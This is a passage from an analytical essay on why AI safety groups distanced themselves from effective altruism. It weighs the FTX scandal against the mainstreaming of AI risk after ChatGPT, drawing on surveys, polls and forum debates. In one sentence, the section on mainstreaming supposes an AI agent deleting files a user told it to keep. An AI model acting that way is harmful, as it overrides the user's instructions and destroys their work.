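where *b* is the prior trend, *F* is 0 before the FTX collapse and 1 afterwards, and *C* is 0 before ChatGPT and 1 afterwards. The researcher wants to know *f* and *c*, the effects of the two events. But in data from the first day of each quarter, *F* and *C* change from 0 to 1 at the same observation and are equal everywhere else, so the data reveal only the sum *f* + *c*. If the share drops by 12 points more than the trend predicts, FTX may account for all 12, ChatGPT may account for all 12, or they may have contributed six each. Collecting more organisations or more years won't help, because *F* and *C* would still be identical in every row.

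Daily data could in principle separate *F* from *C*, but only for those 19 days, and few organisations rewrite their websites that quickly. A board might discuss the EA name in December, hire a designer in February and publish a new site in May. By then its members would have been reading about both FTX and ChatGPT for months. Both events also developed over time. Fortune (2023) reports that Bankman-Fried was arrested a few weeks after the bankruptcy, while ChatGPT gained users throughout the winter.

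Records of when organisations decided to drop EA would be much more useful than the dates their websites changed. If an organisation's directors agreed on 20 November 2022 to remove EA from their home page, ChatGPT cannot have been their reason, even if the page stayed up until spring. Emails and minutes from between FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release could also show what reasons people gave before ChatGPT offered another explanation. Interviews in 2026 are a poor substitute, since someone who left EA out of embarrassment may now sincerely remember leaving because AI had become urgent.

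### Later dates

FTX collapsed and ChatGPT launched in the same month, November 2022, which makes their effects hard to separate. A researcher might look for later cases where a scandal or a big AI story occurred without the other.

| Event | Date | Awkward neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's apology | 9 January 2023 | ChatGPT, 40 days earlier |
| TIME's report on sexual misconduct | 3 February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 4 days later |
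| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | TIME's report, 39 days earlier |
| Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | Zabel's memo, 3 days later |
| Bankman-Fried's conviction | 2 November 2023 | UK AI summit closes the same day |
| Bankman-Fried's sentencing | 28 March 2024 | Closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, 19 days later |

The scandals of January and February 2023 came too soon after FTX for anyone to measure their effects separately, but that hardly matters for whether scandals in general caused the separation. A bigger problem is that public interest in ChatGPT was growing quickly in the same weeks. An organisation that dropped the effective altruism label in late February could have been reacting to the scandals, to the interest in ChatGPT, or to both.

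The release of GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, is no better a test of the mainstreaming explanation. It came while effective altruists were still arguing about the TIME allegations, and in the same month that the press published similar allegations about the rationalists.

The extinction statement is the easiest of the AI events to separate from the scandals, because no major new EA scandal had broken since March. In a single sentence, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If many groups gave up the EA label in the summer of 2023, AI safety's move into the mainstream would be a natural explanation, though some of them might only have been finishing a process that began with FTX. Zabel published her memo three days after the statement,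 so a student organiser who switched from EA to AI safety that June might have been persuaded by either, or by the AI safety groups that already existed at Stanford and elsewhere.

Bankman-Fried's conviction put the fraud back on front pages almost a year after the bankruptcy, but its timing makes it a poor test of the scandal explanation. It fell on 2 November 2023, the day that governments and AI companies finished their first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The trial had lasted a month, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, so people following it had heard weeks of damaging evidence while others were preparing for the summit. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman 15 days after the verdict. Anyone who decided that November to stop mentioning EA could have been reacting to the fraud, to ministers' new interest in advice on AI, or to the board's decision.

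The sentencing is the easiest of the scandal dates to separate from other events. DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* (2024) places it on 28 March 2024, nearly five months after the verdict, and no AI event that week was comparable to ChatGPT or the summit. Effective altruists were already discussing Leif Wenar's critical essay *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, but it would push people in the same direction as the sentence. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April, after a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty, complicates the dating more. It removed a well-known organisation from the field, and researchers should not count that as a reaction to Bankman-Fried.

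But people learned little from the sentence. They had heard about the fraud in 2022 and the guilty verdict in 2023, and the organisations most sensitive to scandal had probably already acted. A burst of rebranding in April and May 2024 would be good evidence that scandals mattered, but its absence would be only weak evidence that they didn't. The appeal court's June 2026 decision, which ABC News reported, is even less useful, because it came so late and merely left the conviction in place.

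### From arguing for a change to making it

Zabel's memo shows that a motive for separation existed before FTX, but not that the motive would have been enough. Vollmer, for example, was in charge of EA Funds when he wrote in March 2021 that he was interested in renaming it, and it was still called EA Funds when FTX collapsed nearly 20 months later. People often want to change a name and then don't, because a new name costs money, confuses donors and starts arguments. A scandal can prompt the change even if it adds nothing to the original reasons for it.

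By late 2023 some organisations had dropped "longtermism" from the names of teams or funds. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023), Barnes listed several changes he had noticed over about six months. Open Philanthropy's "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team, which Zabel had led, had become "GCR (global catastrophic risks) Capacity Building". The Longtermism Fund, which Giving What We Can had helped to run, had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes guessed that worries about longtermism's image explained almost all of this. He found it disorienting that a community which had promoted the word so loudly in 2022 was now "essentially disowning" it without saying why.

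Zabel replied that PR was not her main reason, and cited her summer 2022 draft as evidence. Since the draft predates the FTX collapse of November 2022, the collapse can't have given her the idea. But this doesn't fully answer Barnes, who had blamed concern about longtermism's image and hadn't mentioned FTX. Longtermism could have had an image problem before the collapse. The memo includes some concern about reputation, although most of it is about other things. Zabel added that forecasts that powerful AI would arrive sooner had moved her substantially further towards talking about catastrophic risks directly.

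Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, likewise denied that his organisation chose to describe one of its causes as "reducing global catastrophic risks" for PR reasons. He said several posts, including Zabel's, had influenced the decision. A technical AI safety researcher in the same thread said she was not a longtermist, so the broader wording described people like her accurately. These are statements by interested parties, and someone who had acted out of embarrassment might say the same. But Townsend's account does connect a change made after FTX's collapse to an argument made before it.

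Most of the changes on Barnes's list concern the word "longtermism", and Giving What We Can remained an EA organisation. Only the Open Philanthropy team clearly dropped "EA" from its name. Not everyone had accepted the new direction. In July 2023, *General support for “General EA”* (2023) spoke for what its author took to be a silent majority who didn't want EA "splintered, rebranded, or otherwise demoted".

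If Zabel had kept her memo private, Giving What We Can might not have changed its wording when it did. She published it because she often referred people to it and because effective altruists were then debating how much effort to spend on recruiting people outside EA. That debate came six months after both FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release, and either could have prompted it.

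## Testing the scandal explanation

The collapse of FTX could have led an AI safety institute to take "effective altruism" off its website in four ways. Officials, donors or AI researchers might have begun to think less of EA and avoid anyone connected with it. The institute's own staff might have lost faith in EA's leaders. The staff might not have changed their own opinion of EA but expected outsiders to think less of it. Or the institute might have relied on FTX's money and had to find other funders. People who blame the scandals rarely say which of these they mean, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

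### What each route predicts

| Route from scandal to separation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders think worse of EA | Opinions of EA fall among the people AI safety groups need, and some of them refuse to work with EA groups | Those people know about FTX and don't hold it against EA |
| Insiders lose trust | People leave EA events, jobs and friendships, and criticise EA in private as well as in public | People drop the name and keep everything else |
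| Insiders expect outsiders to mind | People keep their EA beliefs, friends and donations but avoid the name in front of strangers | People avoid the name just as much among friends |
| FTX's money disappears | Groups that FTX funded change more than others | Groups that never had FTX money change just as much |

If officials dislike EA and people working in AI safety know this, then outsiders' opinions and insiders' expectations both contribute to the separation. To find out whether expectations matter on their own, a researcher needs cases where insiders are wrong about what outsiders think.

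The loss of FTX's money could change how a surviving group described itself only if its new donors disliked the name.

### What outsiders think of EA

Most Americans have no opinion of EA because they have never heard of it. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults for the second wave of Pulse, its regular poll on charitable giving. It estimated that 12% of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but that 8% would claim to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked people who claimed to understand EA to explain it. Only about 1% of adults could clearly describe one of its main ideas or name someone associated with it, or between 1% and 2% by a looser standard.

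Among people who really knew of EA, 65% to 70% had a positive view and 20% to 28% had a negative one, depending on the standard used. In the first wave, *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those who met the strict standard were positive and 38% were negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable difference between the two waves, so these figures don't establish a recovery. Only 1% of about 5,600 respondents, or 56 people, met the strict standard, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

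People who had heard of FTX rated EA lower than people who hadn't, at 4.4 on average compared with 5.6. But the share of adults who had heard of FTX fell by three percentage points between 2024 and 2025, to 16%. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published a 2026 survey, so these figures predate the White House memo of September 2026 and the press coverage of EA around it.

Opinions from just before and just after the collapse would be more useful. Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 people in April 2022 for *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* and surveyed the public again after the collapse. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a round-up from June 2023, reports that attitudes among people who knew of EA were still positive and might have improved.

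Opinions of EA were much lower among the few people who knew of both EA and FTX than among those who knew only of EA. The difference was *d* = −1.5, where *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If opinions followed a bell curve, the average person who knew of both would have liked EA less than about 93% of those who knew only of EA. The difference is huge but very uncertain because so few people knew of both. FTX also might not have caused it, since people who follow business news closely enough to know about both may have been more sceptical of EA to begin with.

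Students hardly seemed to connect EA with FTX either. Rethink Priorities interviewed students on several campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, when the scandal was fresh. Of the 233 who had come across EA, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. In May 2023 CEA asked the organisers of university EA groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect. A commenter on the round-up objected that a student could think much less of EA because of FTX and still not mention it when asked what EA means. It would have been better to ask students what concerns, if any, they had about EA.

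The round-up concluded that FTX had not changed attitudes to EA very much overall. That is a fair conclusion about the general public, but AI safety groups don't depend on the public. Suppose 2,000 people in the United States (an invented number) make most of the decisions that matter to these groups, such as whom to fund, hire or invite to advise a senator. Out of about 260 million adults, a random sample of 5,600 would include 0.04 of them on average, so Rethink Priorities would have to run Pulse more than 20 times to expect to reach one. If all 2,000 despised EA because of FTX, the published figures would look the same.

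These 2,000 people would also be much more likely than other Americans to know about both EA and FTX. If the large negative difference among people who know of both is even partly real, it applies most to them.

Researchers have hardly surveyed AI researchers, people working in policy or donors about EA. One commenter on the round-up asked about machine learning researchers, academics at top universities and the Bay Area technology scene, and guessed that their opinions of EA could be much worse than the public's. Someone replied that a survey would be useful, partly because people had competing theories about how AI safety projects should present themselves to the AI community, but that they knew of no plans for one. The round-up also reports claims that FTX had "unusually spooked" people working in policy. Its evidence on donors is anecdotal. Fundraisers said that a couple of large donors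 had become more cautious about funding EA movement-building, but that donations to particular causes had hardly suffered. If so, AI safety groups had some reason to raise money under the name of AI safety rather than EA.

The best evidence of damage comes from the director of EA Netherlands, who was replying to the point that few people have heard of EA. The director reported that friendly organisations had explicitly told the group they didn't want to associate with it in public because of its EA branding. The director wouldn't name them, but thought the problem was worst in the United States and among people who spend a lot of time online, both on the left and among enthusiasts for faster AI development. A researcher at Rethink Priorities agreed that EA had lost credibility with such organisations, but pointed out that this doesn't show another name would do better.

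The director didn't say FTX was the reason. People on the left who dislike billionaires and technologists who dislike AI regulation would both have objected to EA without FTX. The organisations were themselves friendly to EA but worried about what their partners and supporters would think. Their caution hurt EA Netherlands either way. But if each organisation avoids EA because it expects the next one to object, many people can end up avoiding EA even though few of them mind it. The low awareness figures didn't entirely reassure organisers, but they did affect their plans. In a discussion of a later Pulse report by Rethink Priorities, a Dutch organiser said the findings had led their group to move some resources into raising awareness of EA.

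### What insiders think of EA

Effective altruists reacted much more strongly to FTX's collapse than the public did. The most detailed evidence is in Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, from December 2022. The annual EA survey was already under way when FTX failed, so Rethink Priorities worked with CEA to add questions about the crisis. Of the 3,567 people who took the annual survey, 1,012 answered the extra questions, and another 300 people answered them separately.

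Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. People who feel let down may exaggerate how satisfied they used to be. But ratings of current satisfaction in the annual survey also fell after the crisis began, among both people closely involved in EA and those loosely involved.

Of the 951 respondents who gave ratings for both before and after the FTX collapse, 43% gave a lower rating for after, 53% gave the same one and 4% gave a higher one. Two-thirds of the drops were of one point. The "probability of superiority" adds the share who were happier before to half the share who didn't change: 0.427 + 0.5 × 0.532 = 0.693. It would be 0.5 if FTX had made no difference overall. Some readers of the June 2023 round-up thought its reassuring tone didn't fit these numbers. One argued that an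 average drop of half a point is a lot, because people who would rate a community at 3 out of 10 have usually left it and don't answer its surveys.

Respondents blamed people and institutions more than ideas. While 58% had concerns about central organisations such as CEA and Open Philanthropy, and 31% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures, only 25% had concerns about EA's principles. On the question closest to the EA label, 38% agreed that the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly, though only about half of these agreed more than mildly. This is good evidence that FTX made some effective altruists reluctant to use the name, since the question was explicitly about the crisis. Most respondents could also hardly have formed a view of ChatGPT's effect on their careers within a month of its release.

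But it is not good evidence that FTX drove *AI safety* away. The more priority respondents gave to AI and other threats to the long-term future, the less concerned they were about the crisis, the more they trusted EA organisations and the less they wanted to avoid public association with EA. People who prioritised global poverty and mental health were more concerned and more inclined to avoid that association, but they did not react more strongly on trust in organisations. If the scandals had driven people away mainly by destroying insiders' trust, we would expect global health specialists to have left EA first, particularly since they had plenty of other employers and donors.

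Scandals could still have contributed to the separation despite this result. The survey closed on 1 January 2023, before Bostrom's apology and the TIME allegations. People who cared about AI and were already disgusted with EA may not have taken an EA survey. AI safety specialists might also have been less upset but found it easier to leave once ChatGPT had made their field respectable, in which case both FTX and ChatGPT played a part. However, in the 2024 EA survey, people who gave AI risk a high priority were again more satisfied with the community than those who gave it a low one.

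The same researchers surveyed 398 effective altruists between December 2023 and January 2024 and asked what they had stopped doing. The most common answer, from 31%, was that they had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas. Only 5.5% had stopped going to EA events, 4.3% had stopped working on any EA project and 2.5% had stopped donating. This is what one would expect if people mostly feared what outsiders would think, because people who had lost faith in EA would have stopped going to its events too.

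The true gap is probably narrower than the one between 31% and 5%, because the survey will have missed many people who had left. By then, people also gave many reasons other than FTX for being unhappy with EA, and OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman a few weeks earlier. Among the 304 who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% cited FTX as a very important reason, while 16% cited too much attention to AI and the long-term future. The second complaint might well lead people to leave EA, but presumably not people who work on AI.

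EA's recruitment also got worse after the collapse. CEA's public dashboard shows that its newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 to November 2022, then lost an average of 153 a month until September 2023. New pledges at Giving What We Can fell by about 70% in 2023. ChatGPT might have led students interested in AI to skip the EA newsletter and go straight to an AI safety group, but it is a less obvious reason for people to stop pledging money to charity. FTX is a likelier cause of the fall in pledges, either because people were disgusted with EA or because there was less money to advertise it. However, the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours reported no large drop in its figures, and more people attended EA's London conference in 2023 than in 2022. Since 80,000 Hours had long encouraged people to work on AI, this is some evidence that the AI side of EA's recruitment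 suffered least.

### Expected and actual stigma

In 2025 the blogger Matt Reardon argued that effective altruists who call themselves "EA-adjacent" are reacting to the trauma of FTX. He began with the evasive answers that two senior people at Anthropic had given about EA. People who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022, he wrote, now called themselves adjacent to it or said something even vaguer. Most of them still believed the same things and worked on the same problems with the same people, so he thought they hadn't changed their minds about EA but wanted to get away from its reputation.

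Reardon didn't mind people quietly dropping the name, but he objected to their dodging direct questions because he thought it made them look worse than admitting the connection would. Anyone who asks an AI safety researcher about EA probably already knows the researcher has some history with it. Reardon suggested that researchers could say they had been involved for several years, had a lot of sympathy for the ideas and saw their present work as separate.

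Reardon thought that some of these clever people kept making this mistake because they had taken bad advice from communications professionals, and others because they had grown up when even a loose connection with the wrong person could ruin a reputation. But his main explanation was that FTX's collapse had hurt them badly. They had watched a student philosophy club grow into a worldwide movement with tens of billions of dollars behind it, then lose much of that money and its most famous donor within days. Because EA was central to their own lives, he argued, they assumed that everyone else was judging it, when outsiders barely knew it existed and had been far more interested in Bankman-Fried's business, private life and political donations.

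This would make FTX a cause of the separation even if no outsider thought worse of EA. Surveys showing that the public hardly noticed support Reardon's version of the scandal explanation, because they suggest that the fear was exaggerated.

The campus survey helps to explain how a fear like this could persist among people who regularly talk to outsiders. If 5.6% of students who know of EA bring up FTX, an organiser who talks to 40 such students has a 90% chance (1 − 0.944⁴⁰) of meeting at least one who does. The organiser will probably remember that conversation better than the others. The June 2023 round-up made a similar point about community builders, and one of its authors guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about "EA drama". People who hide their connection with EA also never find out that the listener wouldn't have minded, so the fear can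 last long after the public has forgotten FTX.

Effective altruists do misjudge opinion, even among themselves. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does AI alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend. It asked each group what they thought and what they expected their community to think. The effective altruists expected their community to rate AI and other existential risks at 4.43 out of 5 as a cause, but the actual average was 3.84. The alignment researchers were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured, but wrongly expected them to believe that powerful AI would arrive within five years. AE Studio recruited through two online forums and didn't ask about outsiders, so its results show only that such mistakes are common. But the same method would work well for studying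 stigma, by asking AI safety staff how machine learning researchers feel about EA and then asking those researchers directly.

Reardon's account of the timing is weaker. The 2019 leaders' forum showed that many effective altruists declined the label while its reputation was still good. One reply to him said that in Britain, many people working on EA causes wouldn't have called themselves effective altruists before 2020. The FTX crisis may have given these people a new reason to avoid a label they already avoided. The 38% who told Rethink Priorities that the crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA are better evidence of a change than Reardon's two quotations, which he admitted might have been unfair to the speakers.

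Reardon also saw that people who leave the label make things worse for those who keep it. If most AI safety researchers with an EA background admitted to it, none of them would stand out. As more of them deny it, the rest look more like members of a fringe group and are more tempted to leave too. A short scare in the winter of 2022 could thus lead to a decline that continued for years.

William MacAskill argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, published in October 2025, that the movement's leaders made a related mistake after FTX when they began to judge what they said by its effect on EA's brand. He thought this had failed even as public relations, because online debate withered and more people came to believe that EA was a "legacy movement". If he is right, part of the damage came from the response to FTX, and braver leaders might have avoided it. But MacAskill also listed other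 reasons why EA had become controversial, none of them related to fraud: the left disliked its billionaires, the right disliked SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and the technology industry disliked the dismissal of Altman.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks MacAskill underestimates how badly people think of EA. In *Variously Effective Altruism* he calls the brand toxic, mainly because effective altruists tell people who don't support their causes that they are bad and should feel bad. He also says EA was preoccupied with its image long before FTX. Mowshowitz and Reardon can't both be right about the same outsiders. If outsiders resent being lectured, people in AI safety are sensible to avoid the name, and would have been in 2021, before FTX collapsed.

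### Other reasons to be "EA-adjacent"

Effective altruists who replied to Reardon offered several other explanations. One commenter had stopped identifying with EA before the FTX scandal, after telling CEA staff and others about concerns with a popular blogger and finding their response weak. They suspected that many people felt similarly betrayed after FTX, because EA's leaders had either known that something was wrong at the company or failed to notice. Another commenter disputed the facts about the blogger. The first replied, reasonably, that feeling betrayed can explain why somebody leaves even if the feeling is based on a mistake.

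31% had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders, so this explanation is plausible for a large minority. But people who feel betrayed should criticize EA as much to friends as to journalists, and they should avoid its conferences as well as its name. They might also come back if the leaders changed or gave a full account of what they had known. The follow-up survey suggests few people stopped going to events, though it too will have missed many of those who did.

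The same commenter thought that others avoid the label because outsiders misunderstand what it covers. A liberal Episcopalian might hesitate to say "I'm a Christian" to someone who has only met Mormons. A newcomer who discovered EA well after FTX had decided never to use the name in public for a similar reason. He thought most listeners would picture someone who reads long blog posts and works in technology or finance, and would learn little about how that person decides where to give money. People with this worry would be happy to describe their views when they have time to explain them, and would be evasive mainly in short exchanges. They would also accept a narrower label if one exists. "AI safety" may be that label for many of them, and they would have had reason to adopt it without any scandal.

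A different reply was that people at Anthropic disagree with EA about AI. Many effective altruists think it is an open question whether anyone should try to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which Anthropic is already trying to do. Its staff might therefore not want to speak for a movement that partly disapproves of them. An activist with PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of such systems, had moved away from EA for the opposite reason. She thought much of the movement was hostile to public campaigning and too close to the AI industry, though she still explained her connection with EA when asked.

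To test this, a researcher could compare people with similar histories in EA who now hold different views on AI. If disagreement matters most, employees of AI companies and campaigners for a pause should avoid the label more than safety researchers at universities and non-profits, whose views are closer to the EA mainstream. If FTX matters most, all three groups should have become more reluctant to use the label at about the same time.

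Another commenter thought power was the obvious explanation, because more people from EA are near real power than in 2018, and powerful people have tactical reasons not to say what they think. The reply was that if EA had an excellent reputation, they would have tactical reasons to advertise the connection. Power makes a bad reputation more damaging but doesn't create it, so FTX and access to power could multiply each other's effects. A Senate adviser might lose a job for belonging to a disgraced movement, while a graduate student would lose little. The best evidence would come from following the same people as they move into jobs near power. If they drop the label when they start, whatever the year, their position matters more than the scandal.

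*The Soul of EA is in Trouble* explains the separation without assuming that EA has a bad reputation. It describes "a tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. They think EA pointed them to the right problem but is no longer useful to them, because they need organisations and political alliances much larger than a niche philosophy can support. If this explanation is right, they should readily tell a journalist that they came into AI safety through EA, whereas people who feared the stigma of FTX would avoid the subject.

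People don't always know which of these motives they have, even at the time. One effective altruist said in the discussion that it was hard to tell why they sometimes called themselves EA-adjacent. They could tell themselves they did it to persuade others about AI safety, when they might really be reacting to EA's low status.

An experiment could avoid this problem. A researcher could show machine learning researchers and congressional staff a short profile of an invented AI safety expert. Half would read that the expert had been active in effective altruism as a student, and half that the expert had been active in an AI safety group. Within each half, some would first read a news story about FTX. People in AI safety would also predict the results. If readers rated the effective altruist lower only after being reminded of FTX, that would support the view that the scandal damaged EA's reputation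 among people who matter. If they rated the effective altruist equally low without the reminder, Mowshowitz's older grievances would be a better explanation. If they rated both experts the same with or without the reminder, but people in AI safety had predicted a heavy penalty, Reardon would be right that the fear of stigma exceeds the stigma itself.

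## Testing the mainstreaming explanation

In 2015, people often came to worry about AI by the route that Claire Zabel's memo called "EA-first". Anyone who rejected an early step, such as the moral importance of the far future, was unlikely to get as far as AI. By 2026, people could start with AI itself. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, walking home from her children's elementary school, saw posts by AI insiders warning of human extinction. She could fear for her own children without accepting any theory about future generations. A software engineer might start worrying after an AI agent deletes files she told it to keep.

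According to the mainstreaming explanation, people kept entering AI safety through EA, but many more began to enter in other ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of the 100 people who entered the field in 2021 came through EA. If 60 more came through EA in 2025, along with 340 who didn't, EA's share would have fallen from 60% to 15% without anybody turning against it. The share would also have fallen to about 15% if a scandal had cut the number entering through EA to seven while 40 people still entered in other ways. Researchers therefore need to know how many people come through EA each year as well as what share they make up.

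The field has grown enough for the mainstreaming explanation to be possible. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full-time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. But 80,000 Hours attributes only some of this growth to public interest in AI and much of it to deliberate recruiting and training.

### Public opinion since ChatGPT

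Americans became more worried about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. However, someone can be concerned about AI in daily life because of jobs or cheating at school without ever having thought about extinction.

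In April 2023, a month before the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The signatories therefore did not create the worry, though they made it more respectable.

Concern then fell, and by the end of 2024 only 36% were very or somewhat concerned, according to a smaller YouGov survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov found that the share rose again after March 2025. Gallup (2026) likewise reports that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then became less positive in 2026.

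The dip in public alarm fits poorly with the simplest version of the mainstreaming explanation. If alarm had allowed AI safety to separate from EA, one might expect AI safety groups to have moved back towards EA when it subsided, but there is no obvious sign that they did. A defender of the explanation could reply that one period of alarm was enough. By 2024 AI safety had new jobs, fellowships and government institutes, and these remained after the alarm subsided.

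The newest polls show much more worry. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. That total was 70% among 2024 voters for Kamala Harris and 60% among those for Donald Trump.

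That week was unusually alarming because a researcher had just left Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and Dario Amodei had called on the top American AI companies to slow down together (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). But worry was still high two weeks later, when 73% of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

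Poll results on AI risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the early summer of 2026, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct, and only 27% said yes (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked different questions about AI in general. The figures varied, but each survey found more people negative than positive. It is safe to conclude that AI risk has become a common concern, but not that any particular percentage of Americans expects AI to kill them.

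The public's concern also differs from the one that effective altruists promoted. When Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm by themselves, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Newcomers who share the majority's priorities would have another reason to feel out of place in EA, where much of the discussion of AI has been about systems that escape human control.

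Polls from 2026 allow a new test, though they cannot explain why an organisation dropped the EA label in 2023. If people leave EA when AI risk becomes a common concern, there should be another wave of departures in the autumn of 2026. The scandal explanation predicts no such wave, because there was no comparable scandal that year. But Trump administration officials campaigned against EA by name in the same month that worry surged. Nolan and Forlini quote a Pentagon account that posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. A burst of rebranding in October could therefore again have two explanations, the rise in worry or the campaign against EA.

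### The case for two movements

In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (September 2023), Tom Barnes, who had noticed organisations dropping the word "longtermism", suggested that AI safety was outgrowing EA. His diagrams showed the two closely joined until about 2022, with AI safety then growing into a field of its own. He wanted it to keep growing among AI and machine learning researchers, while EA grew in other causes and as a movement devoted to its own principles. Ideally, he thought, EA would have the same relationship with AI safety as with global health. He called all this rough speculation, and a commenter asked what the diagrams were based on besides intuition.

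Global health shows how far such a separation could go. EA accounts for under 1% of spending there, and a nurse who hands out bednets bought with an effective altruist's donation may never hear of EA, but nobody describes the nurse as having separated from the movement. AI safety was nowhere near this position in 2023, and in philanthropic funding it still isn't. Barnes's comparison is more plausible for the people working in AI safety, because governments and companies had begun to hire.

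One commenter thought this hiring had already changed the field. They wrote that six months earlier, "high hundreds" had been a reasonable estimate of how many people worked on AI safety. Since then, major governments had become interested, and the British government's AI taskforce and related groups alone must have hired about a hundred people. The commenter had also found that many "EA" AI safety people didn't accept EA's habit of comparing all causes impartially and were simply afraid of a catastrophe in the near future. Such people could drop the EA label just because it didn't describe them accurately.

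Effective altruists look for neglected problems, so they have less reason to work on AI safety as other people take it up. A movement that followed this principle would expect to leave some of its causes to others.

William MacAskill made a different argument for separation in 2023. He was commenting on *University EA groups need fixing*, in which a former student group president who had left EA wrote that "Every highly engaged EA I know has converged on AI safety". MacAskill said that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that he would think differently if he had different friends. He suggested that AI safety was now big and prominent enough to have its own movement, so EA could go back to asking how to do the most good without pushing everyone towards a single answer.

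MacAskill mainly wanted to protect EA from AI safety, whereas in the scandal explanation, AI safety separates to protect itself from EA. His argument would have been just as strong if FTX had never failed. It depends instead on AI safety having become prominent, because a movement needs enough people and attention to survive on its own.

By October 2025, MacAskill thought the separation had largely happened. AI safety had its own institutions, and its groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses. Some people had concluded that EA should fade away, and others that it should return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill wanted it to take up neglected questions about a world with very advanced AI, such as whether AI systems deserve moral consideration and how to stop someone using AI to seize power. He compared the state of these subjects to that of AI takeover risk in about 2014.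 On this view, EA's role is to support new causes until they can manage without it, so AI safety's departure would be a success.

But MacAskill thought AI safety still benefited from EA. He reported an argument that people with an EA outlook are far more valuable than others even within AI safety, and quoted Caleb Parikh's list of influential figures in the field who are at least EA-adjacent, including Neel Nanda, Oliver Habryka and Holden Karnofsky. If Parikh is right, mainstreaming has changed who enters the field much more than who leads it, and newcomers may be closer to EA than they know. For example, someone alarmed by Amodei's essay in September 2026 may not have known that Amodei had signed the Giving What We Can pledge.

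### Testing the names on the public

If AI safety can recruit under its own name, it matters whether that name appeals to people more than EA's does. Rethink Priorities tested this in three pilot studies that asked people to rate various ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

In one study, about 1,400 US adults rated eight causes. For each cause, they were randomly shown either a moderate description or a more controversial one. The moderate description of AI risk work referred to making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but negligible for climate change and pandemics.

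Another study tested nine names on about 2,100 US adults: effective altruism, effective giving, high impact giving, existential risk reduction, global catastrophic risk reduction, existential security, global priorities research, longtermism and "positive action", a deliberately vague phrase that hardly anyone would dislike. 690 people saw only names, 696 only descriptions and 710 both. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving" did well as bare names, with "global catastrophic risk reduction" just behind. "Longtermism" did particularly badly. Adding a description helped most of the other names, because people who saw a name alone often gave a neutral answer, but longtermism still did badly.

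The remaining study is the only one that compared AI safety with EA. About 1,200 UK adults saw names with descriptions and rated AI safety 6.00 on average, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Pandemic preparedness scored about the same as AI safety, and climate change action about the same as effective giving. Effective altruism ranked above effective giving and below global catastrophic risk reduction, so its average must lie between 5.65 and 5.95.

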